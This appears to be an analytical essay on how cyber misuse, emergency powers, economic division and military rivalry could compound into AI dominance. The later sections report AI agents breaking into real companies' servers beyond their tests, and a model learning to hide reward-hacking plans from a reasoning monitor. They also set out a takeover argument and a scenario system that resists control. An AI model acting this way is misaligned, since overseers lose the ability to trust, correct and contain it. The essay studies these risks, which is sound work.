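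Britain's National Cyber Security Centre received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026 and helped with 337, of which 80 were nationally significant, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. The year before, it had counted 204 nationally significant incidents. Unless the agency changed how it counts, serious incidents fell while AI improved rapidly.

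O Liberal's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*, a Portuguese-language report, says the NCSC has seen a significant increase in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers use ordinary tools on known weaknesses, but they now work faster, more persistently and more cheaply. The attacks took down some services and breached some systems.

The NCSC also considers it "highly likely" that AI-powered malware will be used in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028, which means a probability of 80 to 90 per cent on the British intelligence scale. The forecast gives little indication of how severe the attack would be.

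### Whether attack or defence gains more

Barak expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity. Companies earn money from new features and very little from fixing flaws that nobody has exploited yet. Barak contrasts this with TeX, a typesetting program by the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who stopped adding features in 1990 and has only corrected errors since, so that almost none remain. If AI makes programming nearly free, other software could become as reliable. AI might eventually help to prove mathematically that complex programs do what they should. A small hospital that cannot afford security staff could have AI agents watch its network all night and install its updates.

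The NCSC's findings are consistent with this, but they show why the transition could be painful. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, says in ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* that AI helps attackers find and use weaknesses that organisations have tolerated for years, rather than giving them new ways to attack. Some of these weaknesses are in old industrial equipment that was not designed for the internet and that its owners may be unable to update. Attackers need only one weakness and don't have to wait for a budget, and Barak accepts that they may adopt AI sooner than defenders.

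A good defence could also move some authority to AI. Srinivas L, an executive at the Indian security company 63SATS, told The Telegraph India that the dangerous moment comes when an autonomous attacker meets an autonomous defender and both adapt faster than people can follow. Srinivas sells cyber defences and so has an interest in raising alarm, but the pressure to delegate is real. An organisation that has seconds to respond may let its AI disconnect systems without asking anyone. This delegation is narrow, like the use of automatic guns on a warship, and is easy to reverse as long as the organisation keeps staff who understand its network.

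Defences against a new pathogen take longer to deploy than defences against a cyberattack. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid virus in January 2020, and Britain approved the first fully tested vaccine that December. This was very quick for a vaccine, but the virus had already killed more than a million people.

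A biological attack is much harder to carry out than a cyberattack. Barak notes that an attacker needs materials, equipment and a way to use them undetected, as well as information. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with trained scientists and plenty of money, tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s and failed. But AI can supply some of the expertise such groups lack. In the *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94 per cent of expert virologists on questions about laboratory problems.

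An AI model that answers biology questions well may still not help a novice do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks, some with AI models and others with only the internet. About 5 per cent of the AI group and 7 per cent of the other group completed the core tasks, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, and the results do not rule out a substantial benefit. The trial is the best public evidence that practical skill still matters, but the models it tested are now well over a year old, and it did not measure how much AI would help a trained biologist.

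Since 2025, several developers have added safeguards to their strongest models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. These safeguards do little to prevent misuse of models that anyone can download. Barak therefore treats restrictions as a way to delay misuse while better defences are developed, such as early detection of outbreaks, faster vaccines and checks on orders of synthetic DNA. He says he is less sure whether attackers or defenders will gain the advantage in biology than in hacking. That uncertainty seems right, and it matters more than the uncertainty about hacking because a single successful biological attack could do far more to frighten people into giving up their freedoms.

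### Emergency powers that stay

Governments have often kept emergency powers long after the emergency. Egypt declared a state of emergency after gunmen killed President Anwar Sadat in 1981, and kept it for more than 30 years. France declared one after the Paris attacks of November 2015, extended it six times, and copied several of its powers into ordinary law before ending it two years later. In March 2022, after gangs murdered 87 people in a weekend, El Salvador suspended some legal rights for 30 days. Its legislature renewed the suspension month after month, and police arrested more than 80,000 people. Murders fell sharply, and in 2024 voters re-elected the president by a huge margin.

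Lührmann and Rooney, in *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that they were 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. Emergencies may not cause all of that increase, since the crisis that leads to an emergency can also damage democracy directly, and a leader who already plans to seize power has good reason to declare one. Still, the finding suggests that voters should be wary of emergencies without an end date.

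AI could make temporary powers harder to take back. A government looking for a handful of people with dangerous knowledge has to watch everyone, which used to require an enormous staff. With AI it needs fewer people, so there are fewer who could object. After 2001, the US government secretly collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Congress ended the programme in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed it. Barak thinks the leak left American civil liberties better off, though he would not want an AI to leak secrets in the same way. If an AI that kept secrets had been doing Snowden's job, Congress might never have debated the programme.

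Martin's story of permanent surveillance in Western democracies gets a plausibility of only 3, because courts, interest groups and public opinion would resist. Martin thinks smaller losses of freedom are much more likely, and that some could be necessary if the threat were severe enough. So after a real attack, outsiders would find it hard to tell a sensible precaution from an excuse to restrict freedom.

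Barak gives a rough outline of a version in which the emergency powers apply to AI itself. A terrorist group uses AI in a serious but not catastrophic attack. The US government panics and bars new models from general release, leaving the strongest ones to the companies' own researchers and the security services. China starts a secret programme in response, and eventually one side is tempted to strike first. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models was a mild precedent for the government's part in this scenario, though it came without an attack.

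### Whether AI rule is a distraction

Some people conclude that the real danger is what humans will do with AI, and that talk of AI taking over distracts from it. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, an article for the technology site VentureBeat, Franzen (2026) argues that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value its existence. Franzen adds that if it did not, people could fight back with other AI systems of similar power. He is much more worried about people using AI to oppress and kill one another.

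The record so far mostly supports that order of priorities. People ordered the surveillance in China and stole the data in the cyberattacks. The main exception is the OpenAI test in which agents broke into another company's servers without being asked to.

The argument about the future is weaker. It assumes that intelligence brings good goals, which contradicts the argument Vold and Harris set out. An AI could also value humanity's existence and still rule over people, as zookeepers value the animals they confine. The point about friendly AI systems is better, but it has the same gap as the version made by Warwick's critics, since those systems might not take human orders either.

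The two dangers are also connected. In a LessWrong forum discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter points out that the plotters, like a ruler with only AI to enforce his orders, would make it very easy for a misaligned system to take power for itself. Martin similarly notes that in the story where a company takes over the world, the AI might only be pretending to obey. At least in the case of coups, misuse could therefore lead to rule by AI.

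The remedies can conflict, however. Restricting the strongest models to a few trusted parties makes them harder for terrorists to obtain, but it also creates the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues fear. People will underestimate that danger if they worry only about terrorists, and may be too relaxed about publishing dangerous models if they worry only about tyrants.

### From using AI to depending on it

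Rulers have lost power to their own enforcers before. The sultans of medieval Egypt bought enslaved boys and trained them as soldiers, known as Mamluks, partly because men with no local family would depend on their master. In 1250 a group of Mamluks killed the sultan, and Mamluks then ruled Egypt for more than 250 years. In the Ottoman Empire, an elite corps called the Janissaries helped depose Sultan Selim III in 1807 after he had built a rival army. Sultan Mahmud II was able to destroy the corps in 1826 because he had other troops.

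A dictator with AI police is in a similar position. He is only using them as long as someone else could do the work, but he starts to depend on them when he dismisses the last officers who know how. He depends on them even more if only AI can inspect or retrain them. Like Selim, he may also find that building an alternative is the most dangerous thing he can do, because the existing force would be the first to notice.

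*Coup-proofing* (Quinlivan, 1999) describes how rulers in Iraq, Syria and Saudi Arabia guarded against this problem by building parallel armies and having several security agencies watch one another. A ruler could likewise have AI systems from different suppliers watch one another. This would be less reliable if the systems were built on the same underlying model and shared its flaws. Very few organisations can build the most capable AI, so a small state might have no independent second supplier, or might have to rely on a foreign government that could switch both systems off.

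No government has yet replaced its army or police with AI, so this is reasoning by analogy. It suggests that a suspicious ruler who keeps human officers and competing AI systems could stay in charge for a long time. That would harm his subjects, but AI would not be ruling them. Keeping AI under human control would be harder when he died. Human guards whose ruler dies have to bargain with generals, officials and his family, who all have some power of their own. If AI had taken over the work of all those people, the systems could settle the succession by choosing whom to obey next.

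## Whether the three pressures strengthen one another

None of the three pressures alone would lead to rule by AI. Armies have delegated tasks but kept authority, economic change could leave most people powerless without putting AI in charge, and misuse begins with a person giving orders. The compound scenario therefore depends on the pressures making one another worse, so that a society that could have handled any one of them fails under all three.

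### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two ways AI could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. A decisive catastrophe is caused by a single event. The usual example is a hypothetical superintelligent AI that is told to make as many paperclips as possible and kills everyone because people might switch it off and their bodies contain useful material. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken society until it cannot survive a shock it would once have absorbed. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which no single emission matters much. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review that adopts the distinction, adds that accumulative risks can arise even if every AI system works as its designers intended.

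Kasirzadeh's model comes from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex whole affect one another. It has four stages:

1. A disturbance starts somewhere, and it may be as small as a bug in one AI model.
2. It spreads along existing connections, such as shared data or a power grid.
3. It grows, because other systems build on the error or because its effects come back round in a feedback loop.
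4. It pushes the whole past a threshold, where a small change has a sudden and very large effect.

The North American blackout of August 2003 went through all four stages in an afternoon. Power lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees, and a software bug disabled the control room's alarms, so the operators did not react. Other lines took on the extra load and failed in turn, leaving about 50 million people without electricity. Most had it back within two days. The model explains well how a small fault can become a large failure, but such failures do not always last.

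### Kasirzadeh's 2040

To illustrate the model, Kasirzadeh imagines the year 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of pre-2025 jobs. Few new ones have appeared, because AI systems maintain and improve themselves. Companies have resisted the taxes that would pay for a basic income, and the richest 0.1 per cent control over 70 per cent of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into American-led and Chinese-centred blocs, each with its own technology and finance, and smaller countries must join one or risk isolation. Governments watch their citizens constantly, and fake images and videos are so common that people can hardly agree on what has happened.

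In this scenario, an AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Essential services stop, and already unstable financial markets collapse. People riot as the economy fails. Years of disinformation have left them unwilling to trust the authorities or one another, which slows the repairs. AI systems in hospitals and communications start to make serious errors in conditions they were not built for. Governments are too busy with problems at home to organise a joint response, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

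All three pressures appear in this story, but they don't contribute equally. Misuse sets off the disaster, and war comes near the end. The lost jobs and rival blocs are mostly background. It is hard to tell how much they matter, since a blackout on three continents would be a calamity even with free trade and full employment.

### Barak's "hot mess"

Boaz Barak links the steps more closely in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, published in July 2026. He guesses that if the arrival of human-level AI goes badly, it will probably be through a "hot mess", his term for a combination of many problems with no single cause.

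His outline starts with job losses that people blame on AI, fairly or not. Public opposition slows the building of data centres, so computing power becomes scarce. AI companies reserve it for their most profitable customers, which widens the gap in access to powerful AI. The terrorist attack and the American ban on releasing new models follow. The government imposes the ban partly because it wants the computing power for itself. Once or twice, a misaligned restricted model acts in the outside world without permission, and the public learns how capable these models are. China stops publishing its own models and begins its secret programme. Barak compares the mood to the race for the hydrogen bomb. Eventually one side believes it has a large but temporary lead and is tempted to strike first.

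This is a better causal story than Kasirzadeh's because each step gives someone a reason to take the next one. It doesn't require anyone to act foolishly, although the government does panic. It is also easier to see where the sequence might stop. For example, officials could restrict only the abilities that helped the terrorists, or China might decide that it gains more from publishing its models than from hiding them.

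### Two British scenarios for 2030

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) sets out five futures against which policymakers can test their plans. The method comes from a first edition, which the office began in 2023 with more than 70 experts. They chose five uncertainties about AI and defined two extreme outcomes for each, which gives 32 combinations. They removed the implausible ones, leaving 13, and the experts voted for the five that seemed most varied and informative.

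For the 2026 edition, the officials rewrote the scenarios and split one uncertainty in two, making six: how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how secure it is, how widely people adopt it, how many jobs it displaces and how far countries cooperate. They score each scenario from 1 to 5 on all six. They assume the British government does nothing new in response, and they do not estimate how likely any scenario is. The experts chose the original five scenarios partly for variety, so having five does not mean that each has a one-in-five chance.

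In "Transformation Economy", AI can do most of what a remote worker does from 2029. Two American companies supply nearly everyone. British unemployment reaches recession levels, and only half of the workers AI replaces find new work. Tax revenue from wages falls as welfare costs rise. Other countries rely on American AI for productivity and defence, and their access sometimes depends on their foreign policy. The AI systems mostly do what their operators intend, and people still approve major strategic decisions but overrule the AI less and less.

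"Take-Off" adds an AI system that is superhuman and misaligned. The United States and China are in an arms race as tense as the Cold War. The leading American system acquired a hidden goal of resisting human control during its training. Officials dismiss the warning signs because they fear losing the arms race. These signs include a leaked memo suggesting that the system tried to copy itself to an outside server. Officials let the system run critical infrastructure, and people almost always approve recommendations that they struggle to understand.

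### What the endings leave out

| Scenario | How it ends | Who holds authority |
|---|---|---|
| Kasirzadeh's 2040 | Blackouts, wars and possibly collapse | Perhaps nobody |
| Barak's outline | A temptation to strike first | Rival governments |
| Government Office for Science, "Transformation Economy" | Mass unemployment and foreign dependence | People, who overrule AI less and less |
| Government Office for Science, "Take-Off" | A misaligned system runs critical infrastructure | People in name, AI to a growing extent |

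Collapse would probably prevent rule by AI, because AI needs electricity, spare parts and many working computers. The blackout in Kasirzadeh's scenario would shut down most of the systems that might have taken charge. Barak's scenario has an open ending, but if one side did strike and win, the winner would most likely be a human government. "Take-Off" comes closest to subjugation, but it assumes that the leading system is misaligned. The other pressures make it easier for that system to gain power, but they do not explain why it resists control.

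*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) supplies some of the missing steps by arguing that AI could damage a society's general ability to deal with problems. The result could be a polycrisis, a set of interacting harms that are worse together than they would be separately. Unemployment and inequality lead to unrest, which weakens the state. Repeated emergencies use up money, staff and patience. The rich, who have private hospitals and gated communities, notice the damage less and have less reason to act. Disinformation makes it harder for everyone else to agree on what is wrong.

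From there, Bales sees three routes to catastrophe. First, a few people might gain extreme power, which would still be human rule. Second, competing groups might hand decisions to AI to keep up with one another, until AI makes most of the choices that shape society without any AI system having tried to take power. Third, AI systems might deliberately seize power, which would be easier if a government or company already held most of it. Bales cites a suggestion that the Spanish conquered parts of South America more easily than North America because power in those parts was more concentrated, so a single strike could capture more of it.

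Both routes to AI rule need a crisis bad enough to stop people from resisting but mild enough to leave the data centres running, which rules out many of the worst disasters. They also need AI systems whose decisions prevail when people object, either because the systems are misaligned or because nobody can govern without them. The gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe fits these conditions better than Kasirzadeh's storm scenario because it needs no collapse.

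### How each pressure could feed the others

Most feedback loops die out, so showing that the pressures affect one another isn't enough. If military tension rises by 10 points and leads to trade restrictions that add 5 more, and every further round adds half as much as the one before, the total rise approaches 20. In general, if each round adds *g* times as much as the one before, an initial rise of 10 grows to 10/(1 − *g*) when *g* is below 1. At *g* = 0.9 the total is 100, and if *g* is 1 or more the total grows without limit. Bales likewise says that a loop is most worrying when its effect fades slowly or not at all. Nobody has a reliable value of *g* for any loop among these pressures, so history has to serve as a rough guide.

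The evidence that military rivalry leads to economic fragmentation is very strong, because governments have deliberately restricted trade with their military rivals. In 1949 the United States and its allies set up a committee, CoCom, to keep militarily useful goods from the Soviet bloc, and it lasted until 1994. The American chip controls of 2022 were also meant to keep such goods from a rival. However, military rivalry has not usually divided societies internally. Governments needed ordinary people to fill mass armies, which gave those people leverage, and in 1918 Britain gave the vote to nearly all men and many women. People would not have this leverage if armies needed few soldiers.

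The classic case of **economic fragmentation leading to military rivalry** is Japan in 1941. The United States, which supplied about four-fifths of Japan's oil, cut off the supply that summer. Japan's leaders decided to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies, and attacked Pearl Harbor in December to stop the American fleet from interfering. The embargo was itself a response to Japanese conquests in China and Indochina, so military aggression led to economic pressure, which in turn led to a much larger war. But most embargoes do not end in war, and four years after the United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022, China had not attacked Taiwan.

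Hacking offers a clear example of military rivalry leading to misuse. The US National Security Agency found a flaw in Microsoft Windows and built a tool to exploit it. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April 2017, and a month later attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a malicious program that locked computers in about 150 countries. The attack cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million, a figure Bales cites. Military AI could leak in the same way. But Microsoft had released a fix two months before the attack, and organisations that had installed it were much safer.

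**From misuse to military rivalry.** The attacks of 11 September 2001 show that a small group can prompt a large military build-up without necessarily increasing rivalry between major powers. Within a month the United States had fired missiles from drones in Afghanistan, and over the following decade its defence spending more than doubled in cash terms. But most of the extra money paid for wars against insurgents, and for several years the United States and Russia cooperated more closely against terrorism.

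The evidence that **economic fragmentation leads to misuse** is weaker. *Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2016) covers more than 800 elections in 20 rich countries since 1870 and finds that far-right parties increased their vote share by about 30 per cent after financial crises. It finds no such increase after ordinary recessions, so job losses from AI might not have that effect unless they also caused a banking crisis. A vote for an extreme party may put someone in office who is willing to misuse AI, but it is not itself misuse. Rival blocs may do more to encourage misuse by protecting criminals. In January 2022, Russia arrested members of the ransomware gang REvil at America's request, but that cooperation ended soon after Russia invaded Ukraine the next month.

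The best example of **misuse leading to economic fragmentation** is the US order of June 2026 against Anthropic's models, which cut off even close allies over fear of misuse. But the government soon relented over one of the models, and the order did not break up an alliance.

The best-supported loop is therefore between military rivalry and trade. The links that involve displaced workers are much less certain. This weakens the compound scenario, which relies largely on ordinary people losing their leverage to explain how subjugation would come about. The historical cases are also a biased sample, because anyone looking for links will remember the embargo that preceded Pearl Harbor and forget the embargoes that did not lead to war.

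### What people do in strategy games

History has no example of a race to build superhuman AI, so researchers have asked people to act one out. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a Paris session of the game Intelligence Rising, played by 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

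The players' decision is modest evidence that people under competitive pressure will choose trade restrictions. The moderator, not the players on the Chinese side, introduced the increased danger of war, so it is not the same kind of evidence.

RAND, an American research organisation, has run a larger series of two-hour exercises in which players advise the president during an AI crisis. Girven counts 52 sessions across nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 hours of play. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on "Two Moonshots", a scenario about rival national AI projects. Players who believed that the first country to succeed would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response that bypassed normal government processes. This suggests another connection between military rivalry and misuse. A leader who wanted to escape legal limits would find it easier if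 his advisers already saw those limits as a handicap in the race.

RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* explains the aggression with a formal model in which the United States and China face a prisoner's dilemma. Both economies grow fastest if the two countries cooperate, but each country does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, so both choose sabotage. The danger increases when the model includes decisive new weapons and the possibility of striking first. The conclusion depends on the payoffs, and the dilemma could disappear if both sides gave more weight to what they stood to lose from a conflict.

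Real governments would not know their payoffs, or even how close their rival was to success. In Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger lies in the long, ambiguous period before anyone builds human-level AI, when governments may miscalculate. That makes Barak's ending somewhat more plausible, because a government could strike in the mistaken belief that it was ahead.

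Games have limits as forecasts. The players know that nobody will die, and they have no voters, generals or business lobbies to answer to. A crisis exercise also has to include a crisis, so it cannot show how often one would occur. Girven says RAND's exercises are meant to improve preparedness rather than predict events.

### Links that hold the pressures back

Some of the same connections make subjugation less likely. Rival blocs may go to war, but they also make it harder for any one government or AI system to rule everyone. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the plan for deterrence by sabotage that *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* discusses, depends on a willingness to attack. The threat prevents a monopoly of power if it works, but if it fails, the sabotage may start the war that Barak fears.

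Economic division can also slow AI development. In "Open Frontier", another of the Government Office for Science's scenarios, conflict disrupts supply chains after 2028 and computing power runs short. By 2030, AI still cannot do open-ended work reliably, so employers and governments continue to need people. The blocs are deeply divided, criminals have powerful open models, and some AI systems escape their operators' control for a time. Even so, this scenario is further from AI rule than "Take-Off".

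Accidents and attacks may frighten governments into cooperating. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war, and within ten months they had agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. Five months after the Chernobyl accident in 1986, governments adopted a convention that obliges countries to warn one another of nuclear accidents. In the British scenario "Augmented Growth", dangerous AI incidents lead to better safety research and shared standards among allies, although some countries probably cheat.

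*The future of AI*, a set of scenarios from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, includes a story in which AI misuse first divides the great powers and then gives them a shared interest in controlling it. Enthusiasts strip the safeguards from a powerful open model at the end of 2027, and criminals use it to attack shops, transport companies and city governments. Relations between the great powers worsen because each ignores attacks on its rivals. Then the damage becomes so great that the United States, the European Union and China pass matching laws against publishing models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. By then the dangerous model is already on the internet, so the laws can only stop later models from being published.

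Public resistance is another brake, but it can also do harm. In Barak's outline, opposition to data centres makes computing scarce, which increases inequality. He also worries that governments might swing between restricting AI and rushing to deploy it. They could keep it out of hospitals and cars, where it would save lives, while hurrying it into weapons, which voters rarely see.

Bales accepts that accidents could lead to careful regulation and that a polycrisis could make people warier of AI. He doubts that this wariness would help much overall, because a society in polycrisis is less able to act on it. That is plausible, but it assumes that society has already been weakened when the warning comes. Whether an incident strengthens or weakens the other pressures may depend a good deal on when it happens. A serious incident while courts, regulators and diplomats are still working normally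 could lead to something like the test ban, while the same incident after years of unrest might lead only to emergency powers.

### The comparison with 1914

Barak compares his "hot mess" to the First World War, which none of the participants intended to become a four-year global conflict. Structural causes had built up over years, and a Bosnian Serb triggered the war by shooting the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne on 28 June 1914. Within six weeks, most of Europe's great powers were at war.

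One part of the comparison is very close. Germany's generals expected Russia to complete a huge expansion of its army by 1917 and thought they could no longer win a war after that. Their chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, had argued in 1912 that if war was coming, it should come soon. Barak imagines a government reasoning in much the same way about a temporary lead in AI.

But that reasoning also makes the war look less like an accident. Historians disagree about how deliberate it was. Fritz Fischer argued in 1961 that Germany's leaders had accepted the risk of a great war in order to gain power in Europe, while Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) spreads responsibility among several governments. If Fischer is closer to the truth, the main lesson is about reckless leaders rather than accumulated pressures.

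The comparison is poor on economics. Europe in 1914 had not split into separate trading blocs, and Britain and Germany were among each other's most important customers. Their trade did not prevent the war. So the case does not support the idea that economic fragmentation is a necessary step, though it shows that prosperity and trade are weak protection.

The great powers confronted one another over Morocco in 1905 and 1911 and over the Balkans in 1908 and 1912, without a general war. On an accumulative model, these crises gradually weakened the peace. They could equally show that diplomacy usually worked and that Europe was unlucky in 1914. We cannot tell which interpretation is right from the outbreak of war alone.

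Finally, the war destroyed four empires and killed millions, but people still governed every country afterwards. The comparison is good evidence that several pressures and one trigger can produce a disaster that few people wanted, though it doesn't show how AI would come to rule the survivors.

### Whether anyone could test the model

One objection Kasirzadeh answers is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, so a social breakdown caused by AI would not be an existential catastrophe. She replies that the modern world is far more connected than any earlier civilisation, and that the Covid pandemic showed how quickly a local problem can disrupt economies and supply chains everywhere.

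The reply shows that a breakdown could be global, but not that it would be permanent. Earlier societies sometimes recovered with help from neighbours who had escaped, and a global breakdown would rule that out. Covid is a poor example of a lasting breakdown, since world output passed its 2019 level in 2021 and the international connections that spread the virus also carried vaccines.

The other objection is that the model is too complex and unpredictable to be useful. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is an advantage because it reflects how societies work and helps researchers identify the thresholds, compounding effects and early signs of instability to monitor. She recommends using computer simulations to refine the hypothesis.

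This describes a feasible research programme, which is a fair answer to the charge that the model is useless, but it doesn't yet make the model testable. Kasirzadeh leaves the position of the thresholds to other work, and lists early warning signals and the interaction of different feedback loops among the open questions. Her diagram of accumulating risk even includes temporary recoveries. As it stands, no record of events would count against the model, because a calm decade could mean that risk is building up unseen, a crisis could mean that a threshold is near, and a recovery could be temporary.

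Other work on the idea has the same difficulty. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026), which looks at harm from everyday use of AI, presents its scenario as an illustration, not as evidence that events follow such a path. A numerical model may not resolve the difficulty either. *The Limits to Growth* (1972) used a computer model with many feedback loops to explore how population and industry might outgrow the planet's resources, and researchers still disagree about how well the model has performed.

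A testable version of the claim that the three pressures strengthen one another would have to specify in advance which links it predicts, how strong they are and how fast they act. For example, it might predict that each major AI-assisted attack will lead, within a year, to more new trade restrictions than the existing trend would produce. It could also use a result from ecology. Scheffer and colleagues showed in *Early-Warning Signals for Critical Transitions* (2009) that many systems recover more and more slowly from small shocks as they approach a threshold. If AI is reducing a society's resilience, its power grids, markets and public services should take longer to recover from shocks of similar size.

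Researchers could check whether recoveries are getting longer by using records that companies and governments already keep. If recoveries grew steadily longer, that would be a reason to take the accumulative model much more seriously. If they stayed as quick or got quicker for several years while AI spread through the economy, that would count against it. The recent fall in Britain's serious cyber incidents is slightly reassuring, but it shows how often such attacks happen, not how long victims take to recover.

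## Whether people could take control back

People have taken power back from foreign empires, military juntas and emergency governments. For the compound scenario to end in lasting rule by AI, something would have to stop them from doing so again.

There are three main arguments that something would stop people from taking control back. In the takeover argument, misaligned AI systems use the disorder to seize power and then defend it. In the dependence argument, no AI system seeks power, but people depend on AI too much to stop using it, and anyone who stops alone loses out to rivals. In the handover argument, people give AI authority because they expect it to govern better than they do. Evidence against one argument can strengthen another. For example, if AI systems always obeyed, the takeover argument would fail, but people would probably come to depend on AI more.

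### The takeover argument

The argument has five premises:

1. Some powerful AI systems pursue goals that nobody intended.
2. Power over people would help them achieve those goals, and being switched off would prevent it.
3. They can gain power before people notice, or even though people notice.
4. War, unemployment or an emergency makes people slower to resist.
5. Once in power, the systems can stop people from removing them.

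Before criticising the argument, *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) gives the usual reasons for expecting superhuman systems to have goals: systems that pursue goals are worth more money, and training may produce them even when developers are not trying to.

Paul Christiano, who until this year headed safety at the US government's main AI agency, thinks the risk of a takeover within three years is high. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), the published text of his Hinton Lectures, he defines a takeover as a situation in which even the American president could no more stop the AI systems than an ordinary person could stop the US military. He argues that current training rewards models for high scores, and that they increasingly cheat and lie to get them. In his view, the OpenAI test in which agents broke into Hugging Face's servers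 followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. The main differences were that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles and did not aim to take over completely.

Those omissions are large because they make up most of the second premise. The incident is better evidence for the third premise, since the agents continued for days.

The fifth premise deserves more attention than it gets because permanence depends on it. Human rulers lose power when they die, run out of money, face a foreign army or lose the loyalty of the people who enforce their orders. Software does not grow old, and copies of the same system might never desert one another. But computers wear out, and making new ones takes thousands of skilled workers in many countries. AI rulers would be vulnerable to a strike until they had robots that could do this work. They could try to force people to work, as slaveholders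 and occupying armies have done for long periods, so the workers would have a chance of regaining control but no guarantee.

Poland shows how long such a chance can take to arrive. Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided the whole country between them by 1795. Large uprisings in 1830 and 1863 failed, and Poland regained independence only in 1918, after all three empires had collapsed. The Poles had kept their language and church, but they also needed their rulers to fight and lose a war. If AI systems ruled everywhere and did not fight one another, that opportunity might never come. Poland is also a favourable example, since the Kingdom of Hawaii lost its independence in the 1890s and has not regained it.

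### How current AI systems behave

Several investigations in 2026 are relevant to the first three premises. In one, Britain's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. The institute had left internet access on, and the model ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its public models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test in nine of 43 runs and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

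Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases in which Claude models got into real companies' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the tests were mistakenly connected to the internet. Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases. A later search of roughly 481 million transcripts found all four and nothing else as serious.

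So severe cases seem rare, though the first search shows that a company can miss one. The models believed they were in a simulation, which makes their motives look less sinister but doesn't make the models much safer, because a system that mistakes the real world for an exercise can still do damage.

An earlier OpenAI study, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025), gives a reason to be careful with reassuring results. The researchers trained a model on programming tasks and had a second model read its written reasoning, which often revealed plans to cheat, for example by making a program pass its tests without doing the job. When the researchers penalised the model for writing such plans, it learned to go on cheating without mentioning it. Anyone reading only the reasoning would have thought the problem was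 going away. Baker and colleagues therefore advise developers not to apply strong training pressure to models' written reasoning.

### How much the tests can rule out

Anthropic argues in its *Risk Report* (2026) that serious hidden misalignment in its models is very unlikely. It considers catastrophic harm from known misalignment "likely to be mitigated", but harm from unknown misalignment that affects everything a model does only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. It also accepts that dangerous abilities might appear suddenly as models grow.

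METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI models, reviewed that part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in July was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because the safeguards or training had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside. The review was fairly light and relied entirely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing.

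If the risk is low because AI's abilities are weak, that reassurance will not last long. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two weeks later and based on much more access, found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research. Sienicki and Sienicki call the difference between what AI can do and what people can supervise the "capability-control gap". They point out that a growing gap does not prove that control is inadequate, because there may be some margin left, but nobody has measured that margin.

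A model may also recognise that it is being tested. It would probably then behave better, which could hide a problem, but tests can also exaggerate one. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reasoned about how they were being evaluated respected warnings more in real use than in similar tests. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, concludes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught them to do well on the tests.

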